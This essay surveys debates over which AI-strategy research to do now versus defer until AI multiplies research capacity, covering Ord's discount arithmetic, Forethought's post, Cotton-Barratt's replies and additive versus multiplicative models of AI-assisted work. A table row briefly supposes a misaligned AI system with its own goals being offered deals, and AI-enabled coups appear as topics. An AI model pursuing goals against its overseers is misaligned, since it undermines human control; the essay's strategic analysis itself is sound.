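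Growth means using labor now to get more labor later. Ord thought an extra hour spent building a movement early on could produce a hundred extra hours of work later. He gives an example from his own life in *Broad Timelines* (2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. In 2009 he and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Such growth slows once the people easiest to persuade have joined, and a movement that grows too quickly may lose its values or collapse.

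Serial depth is the number of stages that have to happen one after another. If a theory needs six results, each of which depends on the one before and takes a year, a thousand researchers who start two years before the deadline will be too late. Ord was least sure about this effect, because the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

He concluded that the field should spend the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He thought it plausible that, because of nearsightedness, specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or makes a subject respectable enough to attract other academics.

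That estimate assumed a long wait. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the most prominent AI researchers said 2050. In 2026 his own median date for AI that transforms the world was 2038, only 12 years away. Researchers can now see the problem more clearly, so they lose less by working on it directly, and a new movement has less time to grow. But Ord's 80 percent range is very wide, from 3 to 100 years.

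In 2026 a curator of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do the most good they can, brought back its copy of the essay, which the Global Priorities Project had first published. The curator asked whether the movement should have spent the past decade building more money, influence and general expertise. This is hard to judge, partly because research and growth overlap. Ord recalls that when he first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years earlier, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners, some of whom presumably joined because early research had given them something to build on.

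### Waiting for a hundredfold increase in capacity

Researchers at Forethought apply similar reasoning to AI strategy, the study of how AI may change the world and how people should respond. Their post *Which questions can’t we punt?*, online by April 2026, grew out of discussions about which questions matter. *What would adults in the room know about AI risk* mentions a retreat session that Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt ran on the subject.

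The post notes that the field has more open questions than it can answer. At some point, AI and growing public attention will give people far more capacity to work on them. An extra month of today's research will then have added very little, unless it informed an earlier decision or helped bring about the new capacity sooner. The post therefore recommends working mainly on questions that people have to answer before that capacity arrives.

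The post's marker is the date when capacity for strategy research reaches a hundred times today's level, plus a month or two for the new capacity to produce results. Its guess is that this will take about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15.

A hundredfold increase in five years would mean a doubling about every nine months. If growth were steady, the field would do about 1.5 percent of its five years of work in the first year and about 60 percent in the last. Over 15 years, the same increase would mean a doubling every 27 months.

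The post divides several subjects into questions researchers should consider now and questions they should leave for later. The table gives some of its examples.

| Subject | Worth some work now | Better deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Rules for managing weaker AI systems | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents |
| Seizures of power | Coups and concentrations of power that could happen soon | Coups that only much stronger AI would make possible |
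| AI welfare | When AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and which early decisions would be hard to reverse | Exactly how companies should respond to what AI systems report about themselves |
| Deals with AI systems | Whether systems able to make deals will appear early | Exactly which goals would lead a misaligned system to accept a deal |
| Space | Concepts that would help later researchers | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division |

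Some questions within a deferred subject may still need attention now. For issues that mainly concern the later stages of AI development, the post recommends assuming that a question can wait unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. It treats questions about timing as a general exception, since nobody can safely defer an issue without some idea of when it will come up.

Nearsightedness is again part of the reason for this rule. Some of the work the post recommends deferring assumes that superintelligent AI will arrive in a world much like today's. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) points out that the world may already be very different by the time people face the biggest challenges. A legal system designed now for that period might not fit the institutions that exist by then.

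The post also makes an exception for questions that require a long series of steps, each building on the last. One example is how beings that differ enormously in intelligence and size could live together in healthy ways. The answer may not matter until much later, but the post suggests that people may need to start now because finding it could require new theory and many years of thought.

Later researchers will be able to use the same argument for waiting, because AI will still be improving when they take over. Starship planners wait until the best departure date, but researchers studying a question of strategy have to start early enough for someone to use the answer.

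Even for deferred questions, the post recommends doing a little work now to get a rough first answer, partly because the judgment that a question can wait may be wrong.

### How much less is a deferred question worth?

Ord replied in the comments that the argument would work if people knew which topics AI would later cover. They don't, and Ord thinks this uncertainty weakens the argument considerably. In his example, there is a 50 percent chance that later researchers will do more than a hundred times as much work on a topic before anyone needs the results, and a 50 percent chance that they will do no appreciable extra work. The second outcome is possible because AI progress might happen inside one company that ignores the topic, or people might need the results sooner than expected.

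If the later work arrives, today's contribution is worth less than 1 percent of what it would otherwise be. If it doesn't, today's contribution keeps its full value. The average is therefore about half the full value. With a chance *q* of a hundredfold increase, the share that remains is

(1 − *q*) + 0.01*q*

The table's last column shows how much better a late-stage topic must be than an early-stage one, before this discount, to remain the better choice.

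| Chance that later work arrives in time | Share of value that remains | Advantage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | None |
| 50% | 51% | 2 times |
| 75% | 26% | 4 times |
| 90% | 11% | 9 times |
| 99% | 2% | 50 times |

Ord points out that people's options often differ this much. Someone with unusual knowledge of space law might be more than twice as useful there as on any early-stage question, and if so should stay with it even at a 50% chance of later AI help. He therefore treats that chance as one factor in choosing a topic and would not use it to rule topics out.

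Suppose the amount of later work in a field is equally likely to increase a hundredfold or not at all. Today's contribution is then worth about 50 percent of its full value on average, and nearly all of that comes from the case in which no help arrives. A planner who looked only at the average amount of later work, which is about fifty times what it would be with no increase, would wrongly put the figure at 2 percent.

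Ord says he isn't sure how best to relax his assumption that later help is either overwhelming or absent. One way is to add a middle case, with a 50 percent chance of a hundredfold increase in total work, a 25 percent chance of a tenfold increase, and a 25 percent chance of none. If the value of a contribution is inversely proportional to the total amount of work, today's contribution is worth 28 percent of its full value on average, and 25 of those percentage points come from the case without help.

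For a whole field, Ord assumes logarithmic returns, so each doubling of the work on a topic adds the same value. An extra month is then worth half as much on a topic that has already had twice the work. To get the most value, a field should divide its effort so that one more month would be worth the same on every topic. So a topic with a 50 percent chance of being overtaken should get half as much work as an equally important one with no chance of it, and a topic with a 90 percent chance should get a tenth as much.

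If a field has 16 researchers and three equally important topics, with 0, 50 and 90 percent chances of being overtaken by AI, it should assign ten people to the first, five to the second and one to the third. More than a third of the researchers would then work on topics that AI may make redundant. Ord thinks the mathematics supports more work on late-stage topics than the minimal investment the post recommends, especially those that are more important or easier to make progress on.

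The result depends on the assumption of logarithmic returns. In other comments on the forum, Cotton-Barratt defends this assumption as a reasonable starting point for research, where many small contributions add up and nobody yet knows the best approach. He finds it less suitable where people already understand what an intervention will do. It also fails for a topic that produces nothing useful until someone finishes a large piece of work. If the work takes five people, assigning only one is a waste, so the field should assign all five or defer the topic.

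### Planning for the case where help does not come

Cotton-Barratt, replying on behalf of the post, accepted Ord's mathematics but questioned using it to discount a topic's usual value. If work done now on a late-stage question matters only when AI help doesn't arrive, researchers should plan that work for a world without that help. They may then choose a different project, or find that they can achieve either more or less than they thought.

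Suppose a researcher could write a full theory of some late-stage problem, worth 10 units if no AI help comes and nothing if it does. At even odds, the theory is worth 5 on average, less than an early-stage project worth 6. But a short practical guide to the late-stage problem might be worth 15 without AI help, because officials would have to decide quickly and without good advice. The guide would then be worth 7.5 on average, and the researcher should stay with the late-stage problem. If events without AI help would move too fast for anyone to use research, though, the theory might be worth only 4 in that case, or 2 on average, and even the guide might go unread.

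Cotton-Barratt doesn't know which of these effects is larger. He expects worlds without timely help to go worse, but that doesn't establish whether researchers can do more good in them. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes the same distinction for forecasts of when AI will match people, and advises considering how likely each scenario is and how much one's work would achieve in it.

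He adds that researchers may be able to make timely help more likely, and Ord agrees that this could be important. If timely help were worth 1,000 units, raising its chance from 50 to 51 percent would be worth 10, more than any project in the example above. The value of working on the tool instead of the task in this way depends on how much one group can change the odds.

They disagree more about how confident anyone can be that help will come in time. Ord thinks it is hard to be 90 percent confident of this for most important issues. People outside AI companies may not have access to the best tools, and AI may improve at engineering long before it improves at philosophy. Researchers may also need their results early, because other people take time to absorb new ideas.

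Cotton-Barratt finds 90 percent easier to reach. He compares the situation to the time before the Industrial Revolution, when people could reasonably have predicted that humanity would gain much more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon. He expects people to build AI tools for strategy research before the most radical changes, because such tools are an obvious thing to build and many people will want them. Even so, he would base only part of the field's effort on this expectation.

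His analogy works best for problems that are themselves very hard to reach. Going to the Moon required a great deal of industry and science, so the capacity to plan for it had to come first. Nothing similar guarantees that good strategic advice will arrive before, say, the first coup that uses AI. A better forecast of when AI will reach a given level wouldn't settle this, because the case for deferring depends on whether help arrives before the decision. If both came ten years later than expected, that case would be much the same.

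Whether the figure is 50 or 90 percent greatly affects how a field divides its effort, but even at 90 percent Ord's rule leaves some effort for every topic. For a single researcher, a ninefold discount would usually be enough reason to avoid the late-stage topic, unless they are exceptionally well suited to it.

### Decisions and deadlines that come first

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that people cannot leave every problem other than alignment to superintelligent AI, even if it does what they want. They think AI that can do research may produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Some decisions would then come before superintelligence exists, and others would come too quickly for institutions to handle.

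They illustrate the speed by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. People would still need as long as before to read, argue and sleep, so a treaty that took two years to negotiate would span twenty years of technological change at the old pace.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider opportunities that close early. Some close because the first rule anyone adopts for a new problem may be hard to replace, and others because the measures needed take a long time to work, however good the research behind them. In their example, US regulators held a key meeting on the first COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law required 15 days' public notice. Faster research wouldn't have shortened that notice period, but someone could have changed the rule in advance.

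Such delays can mean that a question must be answered years before the decision it informs. Suppose a government will face a decision in six years and needs four years to pass the necessary law. It then has two years to work out what the law should contain. If AI multiplies research capacity a hundredfold five years from now, the help will arrive a year before the decision but three years too late to shape the law.

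A third opportunity depends on people not knowing who will benefit, which philosophers call a veil of ignorance. Countries or companies may agree to share power while any of them could still end up with little, but whichever takes the lead will have less reason to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse think agreements to share power after advanced AI arrives may be possible only before it does. Later researchers could write a better agreement, but they could not restore the earlier uncertainty.

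Early work can also affect when superintelligent help becomes available, how good it is and who can use it. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI tools. *Which questions can’t we punt?* makes a similar exception for work that brings better strategy research sooner.

MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start early on a legal framework for property claims beyond Earth, while the Forethought post would leave the division of space to later researchers with better advice. The post also accepts early work on concepts and coalitions, so the remaining disagreement is about whether early claims will set lasting precedents. If a company or country could establish a claim in the next few years that others would find hard to undo, a simple rule against such claims is worth having soon. The details of how to divide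 distant galaxies can still wait.

Long projects may instead finish too late to be useful. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord considers a book that would take about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80 percent of its value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for this risk. His examples of such options include founding a research field and training students, which also produce growth.

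### Does early work add to later AI work or multiply it?

The discount for deferred questions assumes that human and AI contributions add together, so a large AI contribution makes a small human one unimportant. Gietelink Oldenziel (2025), in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, calls this the additive model. In his multiplicative model, people direct and judge AI systems as a professor supervises graduate students. The better they understand a subject, the more useful work they get from the same systems.

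Suppose people have done ten years of work on a question, and AI will later do the equivalent of a thousand. The table shows what one more year of human work now would add. In the last row, AI needs human direction only for the first hundred years' worth of its work.

| Effect of early human work | Useful work with 10 early years | With 11 early years | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds to AI work | 1,010 | 1,011 | 1 |
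| Multiplies all AI work | 1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |
| Multiplies the first tenth of AI work | 1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

If early work multiplies all the later AI work, Ord's discount no longer applies. The eleventh year then increases the total by 10 percent with or without AI, and under logarithmic returns, equal percentage gains have equal value at any scale. Early work therefore keeps its full value even if AI help is certain to come.

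Early work usually both adds to later work and multiplies it. In the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's files mostly added to Claude's work, while Mathlib's definitions came closer to multiplying it. Ord's reason for investing early in self-improvement is much the same, since a skill raises the value of all later work.

A commenter replying to Gietelink Oldenziel doubted that human supervision would limit AI research for long. The commenter thought that better ways of checking AI systems' work would help more than knowing one subject well, and would help with every subject. If so, the last row of the table is closer to the truth than the middle one, but the early year is still worth ten times as much as in the additive model.

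Nearsightedness also limits the multiplicative effect. A researcher who spends three years learning about a problem that turns out not to matter has no useful knowledge to multiply. Learning general skills, such as recognizing a weak argument or a badly designed experiment, is less risky because researchers can use them on whatever question comes up.

The Forethought post gives another reason to do conceptual work early. AI may learn to do strategy research with existing concepts before it can devise good new ones. Clearer concepts would then make that research more useful, and people would have longer to work on them before AI caught up. Another reply to Gietelink Oldenziel suggests looking for problems that AI can't yet speed up much but could after a few years of human preparation. People could break such a problem into parts that AI can handle, and leave those parts for later.
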